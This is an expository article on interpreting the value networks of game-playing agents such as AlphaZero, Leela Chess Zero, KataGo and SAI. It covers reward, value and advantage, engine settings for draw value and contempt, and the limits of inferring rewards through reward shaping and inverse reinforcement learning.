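# Probing the value networks of game-playing agents to find what they evaluate as good

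## Rewards, value estimates and choices in game-playing agents

A value network is a neural network that takes a position in a game and returns a number estimating how well the game will turn out for one of the players. AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play chess, shogi and Go, uses one, and so does Leela Chess Zero, an openly available chess engine that follows AlphaZero's design. Such a network is trained on the results of a very large number of games, and researchers have had to study it afterwards to find out what it has learned. They have looked for human chess concepts in its internal activity and compared its outputs across positions. They have also made trained agents choose between two things that always went together in training, and edited the internal activity to see which move the agent then chose.

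Much of this work bears on what a game-playing agent treats as good. A chess network, for example, will nearly always rate a position higher if its side has an extra queen and nothing else is different. The network might treat queens as good, or it might treat them only as a sign that its side is going to win, as a bookmaker with no interest in chess would when shortening the odds on the player with the extra queen. Both explanations predict the higher rating, so the rating alone can't show which is right.

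Game-playing programs scored positions long before they learned how to do so through training. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces a two-part design back to the earliest days of computer chess and a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function looks ahead, as human players do in their heads, and an evaluation function assigns each position a number for how good it is. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same two parts. A value network is an evaluation function learned through training, and the terms used to describe it come from reinforcement learning.

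### Reward, value and advantage

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act and then making it more likely to repeat the actions that led to reward. *Reward* is the number that the training environment gives for an event. In chess self-play, where a program plays both sides, the number is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program receives it only at the end of the game, so capturing a queen earns no reward. In a maze, the designer might give 1 when a simulated mouse reaches a piece of cheese and 0 for every other step.

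The *return* is the total reward from some moment onwards. In chess it is simply the final result, whichever move one counts from. In other tasks designers often apply *discounting*, which shrinks a reward the later it comes:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, cheese that the mouse reaches on its third step from now counts for $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so a short route is worth more than a long one. AlphaZero's training applies no discount, so a mate in forty moves counts as much as a mate in two.

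A *policy* gives a probability to each action in each state, a state being the situation the agent is in, such as a chess position or the mouse's square in the maze. Given a policy, three quantities follow. The *value function* $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent (and any opponent) goes on playing as it does. The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ first and then goes on as usual. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

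$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose the mouse stands at a fork. A left turn leads to the cheese on the third step, and a right turn leads to a dead end where the episode stops. Then $Q$ is 0.81 for left and 0 for right. If the mouse turns left three times out of four, $V$ at the fork is $0.75 \times 0.81$, or about 0.61. The advantage is therefore about 0.20 for left and about −0.61 for right.

These quantities depend on the agent's policy as well as the maze. If the mouse always turns left, $V$ rises to 0.81 and the advantage of turning left falls to zero, even though the turn still leads to the same cheese by the same route. An excellent move can therefore have an advantage near zero. In chess, for example, recapturing a queen has an advantage of roughly zero for a player who would always do so.

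Many agents have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates value during training. Training makes the actor's recent choices more likely when the mouse does better than the critic estimated, and less likely when it does worse. After training, deleting the critic would not change how the actor runs the maze. A critic's high estimate for squares near the cheese is therefore evidence about what shaped the actor, but only indirect evidence about what the actor does now. AlphaZero is different because its search still uses value estimates to choose moves after training.

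### How AlphaZero learns and chooses

AlphaZero starts with no chess knowledge beyond the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single network $f$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, that turns a position $s$ into two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The *policy head* produces $\mathbf{p}$, a probability for each move, and the *value head* produces $v$, a forecast of the result on the scale from −1 to +1.

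*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaZero's network processes a position. The input is a stack of 119 planes, each an eight-by-eight grid of numbers. The planes record where each type of piece is now and where it was over the seven preceding half-moves, along with repetitions, castling rights, move counts and the side to play, but they don't record what any piece is worth. The input then passes through twenty layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. Both heads use the activations of the twentieth layer, so whatever the shared layers have learned to encode about queens is available for both the forecast and the choice of move.

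*Search* is the procedure that uses the network's outputs to explore continuations before the program plays a move. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of continuations by repeated simulation. Each simulation starts from the current position and works down the tree, favouring moves with few visits so far, a high probability from the policy head and a high average value in earlier simulations. When it reaches a new position, the program runs the network on that position, and the resulting $v$ enters the averages for the moves that led there. If the game has ended, the rules supply the result instead. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move and then picked a move according to their visit counts. A move with a low probability from the policy head can still be chosen if the positions it leads to keep receiving high values.

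The training games come from self-play. At the end of each game the rules fix the result $z$, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training then takes positions from the games and adjusts the parameters so as to reduce the following loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the difference between the predicted and actual results of the game. The second trains the policy head to match $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the move probabilities produced by a search of 800 simulations, so that it can predict them without searching. The last term keeps the parameters small. The improved network then plays more games, which are used for the next round of training. DeepMind's chess run continued for 44 million games.

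The squared error in the first term pushes $v$ towards the expected result, which in chess is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. For example, if the network cannot tell ten positions apart, and eight led to wins and two to losses, the single forecast with the smallest squared error is the average result, $(8-2)/10 = 0.6$.

The expectation is over AlphaZero's games against itself. A good $v$ therefore predicts the result between two players with roughly AlphaZero's strength and habits, which can differ from the result between perfect players. If an endgame is a theoretical win but AlphaZero's self-play games usually reach a draw from it, a value near 0 is correct. In 80% of McGrath and colleagues' self-play games, a side resigned once the value output gave it an expected score of 5% or less, so the prediction could help cause the result it was trained to match.

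In chess, a value output reflects both a forecast of how the game will end and the designers' ranking of the possible results. They scored a win at 1, a loss at −1 and a draw exactly halfway between, at 0. A value of 0.4 can therefore stand for 70% wins and 30% losses, or for 40% wins and 60% draws. If the designers had scored a draw at −0.5, the second forecast would have had a value of 0.1, with the same predicted chances of each result. This issue didn't arise for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came before AlphaZero, because Silver and colleagues report that it assumed only wins and losses and estimated the probability of winning.

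### Three senses of "good"

The claim that an agent evaluates something as good can mean at least three things:

1. *It goes with a high predicted result.* The agent's value estimate rises when the thing is present.
2. *It was the source of reward.* The training environment gave reward for this thing, as opposed to something that merely tended to come before it or alongside it.
3. *The agent's choices are steered towards it.* The agent picks the actions that bring the thing about, and goes on doing so when circumstances change, including when the thing no longer leads to reward.

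The extra queen is good in the sense of predicted result. It was never a source of reward, because AlphaZero's training gave nothing for captures. Whether the agent's choices are steered towards queens is harder to say. AlphaZero does pick moves that win queens, but in most positions so would an agent whose choices were steered towards nothing except winning. Only a position in which keeping the queen and winning the game call for different moves could tell them apart, and one such position would not be enough, since a player can misjudge a sacrifice without being attached to queens. (Whether being steered towards something amounts to *wanting* it is a further matter, on which theories of desire disagree.)

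The maze shows that an agent can steer toward something other than what it was rewarded for. If the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner during training, a mouse that had learned only to head for that corner would have collected all the reward, even though the reward came from the cheese. When the cheese is moved, a mouse that learned to seek cheese should take a different path from one that learned to head for the corner.

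Even within one network, the chosen move can differ from the move with the best predicted result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies chess puzzles in which Leela's intermediate layers favour the winning move but the policy head's final output favours another. In 97.0% of these positions, the value head predicted a better result after the winning move than after the policy head's preferred move. Using the value head to infer what the network was trying to bring about would therefore have pointed to the wrong move almost every time. However, this result applies only to the policy head playing by itself. With enough search, the full engine recovers the winning moves, because the value forecasts can then correct the policy head's first preference. What the agent's choices are steered towards may therefore depend on whether "the agent" means the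 network alone or the network together with its search.

Evidence about game-playing agents has to be judged against all three senses. If a study finds that the activations encode queens, or that the value output rises when a queen appears, this is mainly evidence about the predicted result. It does not show whether the agent would choose queens or winning if the two conflicted.

### An evaluation function one can read

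None of this detective work is necessary where a person has written the evaluation function. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed one that fits on a few lines:

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots$$

Each $\Delta$ is White's count minus Black's. The letters stand, in order, for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns; doubled, backward and isolated pawns; and mobility, measured as the number of legal moves. The program would look a few moves ahead, assume that the opponent always replies to make $f$ as low as possible, and choose the move that leaves $f$ highest. The 2016 version of Stockfish, the engine that AlphaZero beat, still scored positions by a weighted sum of handcrafted features, though it used many more of them.

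What Shannon's chess program evaluates as good can be read directly from its evaluation function, in which a queen counts for 9. The function also shows what the program would give up a queen for. Shannon set the king at 200, more than everything else on the board combined, as an artificial way of including checkmate. He expected the machine to sacrifice its queen readily for a mate within its range of calculation. Beyond that range, the count of pieces determines its choice. He also noted that changing the coefficients changes the style of play. If the queen's value were 0 instead of 9, the program would give its queen for a rook unless the mobility term, which subtracts a tenth of a point for each move lost, outweighed the gain.

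Even so, the weight leaves part of the original question open. Shannon gave the queen a 9 because of its connection with winning, not because queens are good in themselves. He took the number from the maxims of chess players, which he described as generalisations from many games with only "a kind of statistical validity", and he thought a player who was a queen ahead might have an easy win. The formula does not include that reason. It has one scale, on which a queen is worth 9 and a king 200, and the program chooses by the total, so its choices really are steered towards having queens, among other things.

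AlphaZero's training explicitly uses the result of the game, but its code contains no weight for a queen. McGrath and colleagues estimated how much concepts such as material count towards AlphaZero's value output by fitting a simpler model to that output. However, the weights they obtained are parameters of the simpler model, and the network may compute its output quite differently.

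## Engines whose code separates the forecast from the preference

Some engines also rely on a trained network but make it easier than AlphaZero does to see what they evaluate as good. Their network forecasts how the game will end, and a few lines of ordinary code set how much each ending is worth. Anyone can read those lines, just as anyone could read Shannon's value of 9 for a queen, and can change them without changing the network.

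### What a draw is worth to Leela

Leela Chess Zero at first gave a single value for each position, as AlphaZero does. Since July 2019, its networks have had a value head that gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss (Leela Chess Zero, *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, 2020). The engine displays them in thousandths, so 395, 324 and 281 mean a 39.5% chance of winning, 32.4% of drawing and 28.1% of losing. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, the expected score is 0.557.

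The same post describes two drawn games from a championship for chess engines. In one, the rival engine Stockfish evaluated the position as 0.0 from move 22 onwards, while Leela estimated the chance of a draw at below one half up to move 50 and gave both sides solid winning chances. In the other, Leela forecast a draw almost from the beginning. An expected score close to one half could describe either game.

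To choose a move, though, the engine has to reduce the three probabilities to one number, and for that it needs a value for the draw. If a win counts 1, a loss 0 and a draw $d$, the score of a move is:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{win}) + d\,P(\text{draw})$$

Suppose that White can choose between a quiet move A and a sharper move B:

| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Score if a draw is worth 0.5 | Score if a draw is worth 0.2 |
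|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.575 | 0.50 |

Under ordinary scoring the engine plays A. If a draw is worth 0.2, it plays B, although the forecast for each move is unchanged. The engine switches from A to B once the value of a draw, $d$, falls below about 0.43.

Leela's developers introduced a setting for this, called DrawScore, in March 2020. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, it adjusts the value of a draw from White's point of view. A setting of 0 gives normal chess scoring, and −1 gives the scoring for Armageddon, a format in which a draw counts as a win for Black. A draw worth 0.2 in the table corresponds to −0.6 on this scale. The user can change the setting with one line in a configuration file, without changing the network's parameters.

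A researcher who understood Leela's network completely could therefore state the forecasts for A and B and still not know which move the engine would play, because the value of a draw is set in the configuration file. Even an error-free probe of the network alone can miss part of what the whole system prefers. This case differs from the puzzles in which Leela's policy head rejected the winning move and search corrected the mistake. Here neither move is a mistake, and which is better depends on how much a draw is worth.

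DrawScore did less than its designers had hoped. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) reports that it had no big effect on the engine's choice of openings. Changing the value of a draw can reverse a choice between two moves only when their scores are close and their chances of a draw differ enough, and perhaps few opening moves meet both conditions.

### Contempt

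In chess programming, *contempt* is a setting that makes an engine avoid draws against weaker opponents. Leela got one in version 0.30, in 2023. It has much the same purpose as a low DrawScore, but it changes the forecast rather than the value assigned to a draw.

The user enters a difference in Elo, the rating scale on which a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91%. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, in *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, describes this as telling Leela that the opponent is 400 points weaker and asking for openings with the best winning chances. Leela Chess Zero's *Releases* calls the mechanism an Elo-based transformation of the value head's output. The code takes the network's probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, converts them into probabilities for players of the stated strengths, and passes the results to the search.

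Under ordinary scoring, move B is 0.025 behind move A. If the assumed rating gap raises B's expected score by at least 0.025 more than it raises A's, the engine will switch to B, even though a draw is still worth half a point. Someone who saw only the moves could not tell whether draws had lost value or the forecast had changed. Leela's code makes it possible to tell, because it has a separate setting for each.

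The settings that Leela Chess Zero's developers recommend make contempt look less like a pure forecast. For opening preparation, they suggest halving its effect as a compromise between "realistic" and "objective" evaluation. They warn that higher values make the engine gradually more aggressive until it overplays. The code still uses the number as a rating gap, but a user who raises it to get more exciting games is in effect giving the engine a preference for risk rather than describing the opponent.

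Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) explains that a bug had reduced the effect of contempt on play with networks that naturally forecast more draws, and that version 0.31 was to include a fix. The fix did not require retraining those networks, so a comparison of their activations before and after it would have found no difference.

Leela also has a setting that controls how much the displayed evaluation reflects contempt. The default of 1 is meant to give an objective evaluation, and the engine displays the values its search uses only when the setting is 0. If contempt is on, a researcher who records the displayed values at the default setting is studying an evaluation that the engine did not use to choose its moves.

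Contempt also doesn't change the policy head, which still ranks moves as it was trained to. The search needs time to override that ranking, so the developers advise searching at least 10,000 positions. With a very short search, the engine may play much as it would without contempt.

Leela's users can also alter its play without retraining it, by changing how the search models the opponent. An entry on the software index Ecosyste.ms describes a method called search-contempt, for games in which Leela starts without a piece. Normally, a longer search finds increasingly strong replies for the opponent, which leaves a side that is a queen down with little chance. Search-contempt stops refining the opponent's replies after a set number of positions, so that they still include mistakes a weaker player might make, but continues Leela's side of the search. The opponent's expected skill is then a number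 in the search code, so a probe of the network would not find it.

### Winning by more

Go players compete for territory, and the one with more points at the end wins. White receives extra points, typically 7.5, to make up for moving second. A player can win by half a point or by forty, and people usually take some pride in the larger win. AlphaGo did not try to win by more. *Chalkdust* magazine quotes a remark from *Nature* that AlphaGo sometimes gave up material because it maximised its probability of winning, whereas human players tend to maximise territory.

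Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, trace AlphaGo's weak endgame moves to its win-or-lose reward. Their own program, also called SAI, plays Go on a small nine-by-nine board. For each position its network estimates the final margin $m$ and a number $\beta$ that grows with the certainty of that estimate. The chance of winning with $x$ extra points is then:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(m + x)}}$$

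If $m$ is 10 and $\beta$ is 1, the chance of winning with no extra points is 0.99995. A careless move that throws away three points lowers it only to 0.9991. A search that maximises the chance of winning therefore barely favours the careful move, and a small error in the network's estimate could make the careless one look better. If the program instead has to win by more than ten points, $x$ is −10, and the chance of success is 0.5 with the careful move and about 0.05 with the careless one.

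SAI can apply this kind of handicap to itself during play. Two parameters, $\lambda$ and $\mu$, set how far it shifts the evaluation towards an even game. When both are 0, the search uses the ordinary chance of winning. When both are 1, it evaluates moves as though the current position were exactly balanced, so each point gained or lost changes the evaluation.

Morandin and colleagues took three strong trained networks and changed only these parameters. When a network played White against itself, its average winning margin was about 10 points at the ordinary setting. The best altered setting added 7.6 points on average, but the network won less often. Against the weakest opponent, the networks won by 7.5 points on average as White at the ordinary setting, and the greediest setting added 23.7 points with very little loss of strength. Applying the new evaluation only when the estimated chance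 of winning was above 50% or 70% removed or limited the extra losses. The networks were the same throughout, so the new evaluation must have caused the larger margins.

KataGo, a stronger and more widely used Go program, applies a preference for points throughout its search. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes its network, whose outputs include the probability of winning, the expected final score with a measure of its uncertainty, and a forecast of which player will own each point on the board. Wu added the score and ownership predictions to speed up learning. If the network loses a game because it misjudged one corner, it can learn which corner from the ownership target but not from the final result. In a shorter training run without these targets, the network needed about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Training an engine to forecast the margin can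 therefore be useful even if its search gives the margin no weight.

KataGo's search does give it weight. If $x$ is the final score difference, the utility of winning or losing is:

$$u_{\text{win}}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) \in \{-1, 1\}$$

Wu then adds a utility for the score:

$$u_{\text{score}}(x) = c_{\text{score}}\, f\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right), \qquad f(y) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(y)$$

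Here $b$ is the width of the board, $c_{\text{score}}$ sets how much points matter, and $x_0$ is the score the network predicts at the start of the search. The function $f$ is steepest at 0 and flattens on both sides, so a few points matter more near the predicted score than far from it. The search uses the network's forecasts as the probabilities and looks for the move with the highest expected value of $u_{\text{win}} + u_{\text{score}}$.

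Suppose that KataGo is playing on a 19×19 board with $c_{\text{score}}$ at 0.5, and that the network predicts a win by 10.5 points. A safe move would certainly win by that margin, for a total utility of 1. A risky move would either win by 20.5 points, with a utility of about 1.15, or lose by half a point, with a utility of about −1.17. KataGo would choose the risky move if its chance of losing were below about 6.6%, because its expected utility would then be higher. An engine that maximised only the chance of winning would always choose the safe move. The difference comes from $c_{\text{score}}$, which is part of the search code.

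The preference also shifts during the game, because KataGo resets $x_0$ before every search. When the network predicts a win by 10.5 points, a win by 20.5 earns a bonus of about 0.15. If the prediction later rises to 30.5, the same final score carries a penalty of about 0.15. Wu, posting on a Go forum as lightvector in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, used "utility" for the quantity that KataGo aims to maximise. He planned to keep the old score estimate in the utility calculation even if the program showed users a different one.

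### What training builds into the network

AlphaZero's single value combines the forecast with its designers' ranking of results. Moves A and B have values of 0.20 and 0.15 on its scale, but a researcher can't tell from these numbers which move would be better if a draw were worth less. The engine's code has no separate value for a draw that a researcher could look up or change.

Even with separate outputs, the ranking influences the forecasts, because they come from games the engine played under that ranking. Leela's ordinary self-play counts a draw as half a point, so Move A's 60% chance of a draw is a forecast for players who value draws that much. If White's draws were worth only 0.2 points for the rest of the game, White would turn down some of them and play on, winning some of those games and losing others. The score of 0.42 in the table combines a draw value of 0.2 with a forecast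 made for a draw value of 0.5.

Training under the new scoring would make the forecast match the preference again. Leela Chess Zero's developers tried this in a test run that played only Armageddon games, but found that White had too little chance of winning from the starting position between strong modern engines. SAI's networks, by contrast, learned mainly from games in which the search maximised only the chance of winning, because Morandin and colleagues found that high values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ during self-play harmed performance. When the altered settings pushed SAI towards larger margins, it was therefore using forecasts learned mainly from games in which neither side had pursued them.

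KataGo's preference for points was present throughout its main training run. Wu set $c_{\text{score}}$ to 0.5 for the first two days and 0.4 after that, and the policy head learned to predict the moves that the search favoured. If a user now set $c_{\text{score}}$ to 0, the search would stop counting points, but the policy head would still suggest moves learned from searches that counted them.

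## What values and choices can reveal in principle

Leela's users can look up how much the engine values a draw, but no setting shows what a trained mouse heads for in a maze, or whether AlphaZero's network values a queen only as a sign of winning. A researcher has to infer these things from the agent's value estimates or its choices. Some of these inferences would fail even if the researcher knew the exact value of every state and every choice the agent made.

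### The reward implied by two value functions

One equation, called a Bellman equation, links an agent's action values to its state values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as follows:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the states that might come next. An action is worth the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Rearranging the equation gives the average reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$:

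$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

In the maze with a discount of 0.9, turning left at the fork has a $Q$ of 0.81. After the turn the cheese is two steps away, so $V$ is 0.9, and the implied reward for turning is $0.81 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0$. On the step that reaches the cheese, $Q$ is 1 and no reward can follow, so the implied reward is 1. This calculation locates the cheese without using its position as an input.

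In chess self-play, reward comes only at the end and there is no discount. For every move before the last, $Q$ therefore equals the expected value of the next position, and the implied reward is zero. Suppose White can capture a queen and does so half the time. The position is worth 0.8 to White after the capture and 0 after the alternative, so $V$ beforehand is 0.4. The capture has an advantage of $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$, but its implied reward is $0.8 - 0.8 = 0$. A checkmating move has a $Q$ of 1 and no reward follows it, so its implied reward is 1.

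This calculation is easy to get wrong. All the values must be from the same player's point of view, so if a network gives the value for the side to move, the researcher must reverse the sign after each move. A finished game must have a value of 0, because no reward is left to collect. AlphaZero's search uses the game's result there instead, and using that result as $V(s')$ would make the calculated reward for checkmate zero.

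$Q$ and $V$ also have to be separate estimates. AlphaZero's network doesn't output $Q$, and a researcher who used the value of the next position instead would be subtracting that value from itself, so the implied reward would be zero regardless of what training had rewarded. The search does keep an average value for each move, but a difference between that average and the network's value for the next position shows only that looking ahead changed the estimate, not that the move earned a reward.

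### Errors that look like rewards

A trained network only estimates $Q$ and $V$. If its estimates are off by $e_Q$ and $e_V$, the researcher calculates:

$$\hat{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) + e_Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[e_V(s')\right]$$

Suppose the network correctly gives the capture of a queen a $Q$ of 0.8 but undervalues the next position at 0.7. The implied reward for the capture is 0.1, but an agent that received a reward of 0.1 for capturing a queen could produce the same two numbers. Finding the same gap after many different captures would not distinguish the two cases, because a network can undervalue a whole class of positions.

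Values can fit the Bellman equation closely and still be inaccurate. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant $C$ to every correct value creates an error of only $(1-\gamma)C$ in the equation. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, values that are all 10 too high produce an error of just 0.1 at each step.

A researcher who knows the reward can check $V$ for errors by playing on from the position many times and comparing $V$ with the average total reward. This check isn't possible when the reward is unknown, because the researcher has no independent total to compare with $V$. AlphaZero's training gave no reward for captures, so an implied reward for winning a queen would almost certainly be an estimation error.

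### Two agents that make the same choices

Designers sometimes add intermediate rewards to speed up learning, a practice called *reward shaping*. A chess program might get a small reward for each capture, for example, but it could then learn to chase pieces at the expense of winning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without changing which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds this reward to every step:

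$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains when it moves to a state with higher potential and pays when it leaves. If the potential is zero at the end of the game, everything cancels over the whole game except the potential of the starting state. The new values are therefore:

$$V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $\Phi(s)$, so the advantages are the same as before. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can make the agent's policy worse in some environment. They traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to added rewards without this form.

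Suppose two agents can each choose between two moves. A win is worth 1, any other result is worth 0, and there is no discounting. Move $a$ wins a queen and leads to position $s_1$, from which the agent wins 90% of the time. Move $b$ leads to $s_2$, from which it wins 50% of the time. Agent A receives reward only for winning. Agent B receives the same reward, but also gains 0.4 on reaching $s_1$ and loses 0.4 on leaving it. This extra reward corresponds to a potential of 0.4 at $s_1$ and 0 at every other position.

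| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $V(s_1)$ | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| $V(s_2)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $Q(a)$ | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| $Q(b)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Implied reward on $a$, or $Q(a) - V(s_1)$ | 0 | 0.4 |

Both agents choose $a$, and both would lose 0.4 by choosing $b$ instead, so their choices don't distinguish them. Their values for the two positions do, but misleadingly. Agent A values the position with the extra queen more highly, although it has never received any reward for a queen. Agent B does receive a reward for winning the queen, yet it values the two positions equally. Someone who looked for a liking for queens in the value outputs would therefore pick A, when the implied reward correctly identifies B.

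It does so only if the values are exact. An agent rewarded only for winning would produce B's numbers if it underestimated $s_1$ by 0.4. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved a related result about agents that are still learning. He compared an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't but whose initial action values are set using the same potential. Both make the same updates throughout learning, and under a broad range of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. A reward can therefore have the same effect as a starting estimate.

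### Why choices leave the reward open

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the full set of rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. The policy $\pi$ is optimal for a reward $R$ exactly when the following holds for every action $a$:

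$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,V^\pi \ge 0, \qquad V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$$

Here $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of each next state under the policy, and $P_a$ contains them for action $a$. In every state, the agent's chosen action must lead to a next state that is at least as good on average as the next state under any other action. These comparisons exclude some rewards but usually leave a whole region of possible rewards rather than a single one.

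A reward of zero everywhere is always in that region, because it makes every policy optimal, including the one observed. Amin and Singh set this case aside for that reason. They also set aside differences of scale. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states, for example, lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This holds for tasks without an end; in a game that can finish, adding the same bonus to every move would favour longer games. They call both kinds of ambiguity *representational*. A third kind, which they call *experimental*, remains when two rewards lead to the same choices in the observed environment but would lead to different choices in another.

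An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more through its choices than one that plays perfectly. Skalse and colleagues analyse agents that choose actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\beta A(s,a))$, where $A$ is the advantage under optimal play and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Such an agent makes large mistakes less often than small ones, so its choices also show how much worse the rejected action is. If $\beta$ is 5, both agents in the example choose $a$ about 88% of the time. This frequency reveals the 0.4 difference between the moves, but it doesn't distinguish Agent A from Agent B.

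Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem that shows exactly what is missing. It concerns an agent that receives a bonus, weighted by $\lambda$, for varying its actions. Pick any value $v(s)$ for each state. The agent's choices will then be optimal for the following reward, and its value function will be $v$:

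$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[v(s')\right]$$

This is the implied-reward equation with $Q$ split into an advantage and a state value. The choice probabilities give the advantage, $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$, but not the state value. The researcher can therefore choose any number for each state, much as the designer in reward shaping chooses a potential.

Skalse and colleagues prove that information lost at one step of a calculation can't be recovered at a later step. An agent's optimal choices can be calculated from its advantages, so rewards that produce the same advantages also produce the same optimal choices. They add that this loss is often harmless, because any reward with the same optimal policies is enough to train another agent to behave well in the same environment. The loss does matter to someone who wants to know whether winning a queen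 was itself rewarded.

### What a change of environment adds

Researchers can reduce experimental ambiguity by watching the same agent in several environments. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps square $y$ is too, but less so, and the agent passes through it when that adds no steps. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. In one maze the agent goes to $y$ if $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4. With a discount of 0.8, that would make $y$ worth at least about a fifth as much as $x$. Two goals also fit the same behaviour in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training.

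An experimenter who could connect states in any way would need few environments to learn how much an agent values each state. Amin and Singh first pair up the states and let the agent stay in one or move to the other. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and the same method finds the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the worst state or the best. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's value on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). For $d$ states and an error of at most $\epsilon$, the number of environments grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$, because a single environment can test many states at once.

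The same method would find Leela's value for a draw without anyone opening the configuration file. If the engine had to choose between a certain draw and a gamble between a win and a loss, and forecast both correctly, it would gamble whenever its chance of winning was above 20% if it valued a draw at 0.2. The threshold would rise to 50% if it valued a draw at 0.5.

Real experimenters can rarely choose freely how states connect, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried many mazes, one at a time, with several settings of a standard method for estimating the rewards. Even with the best combination, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5.

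A new environment does not always distinguish Agent A from Agent B. Suppose the researcher swaps the destinations, so that $a$ leads to $s_2$ and $b$ leads to $s_1$. Agent A chooses $b$, for a value of 0.9. If B's extra 0.4 comes from *arriving* at $s_1$, B's value for $b$ is $0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9$, and it makes the same choice. If the 0.4 comes from *playing move $a$*, wherever the move leads, B's value for $a$ is $0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9$ and its value for $b$ is $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$. B then still plays $a$, unlike A.

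How much a researcher can learn from a new environment therefore depends on which kinds of reward they consider. Amin and Singh allow a reward for being in a state, and Rolland and colleagues allow one for taking an action in a state. Skalse and colleagues also let the reward depend on the next state, which allows a version of B that earns its extra reward on arrival. With such a reward, potential-based shaping leaves the optimal choices unchanged however the researcher rearranges the moves, as long as the final potential is still zero.

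Rolland and colleagues prove exactly when observing an agent in two environments is enough to recover its reward up to a constant, assuming the reward depends only on state and action. Each environment has an unknown value for every state, so $|S|$ states give $2|S|$ unknowns. The agent's reward is the same in both environments, so its choices in the two give equations that connect the unknowns. Two environments are enough if these equations fix all but one of the unknowns. If they fix fewer, rewards that differ by more than a constant still fit the agent's choices.

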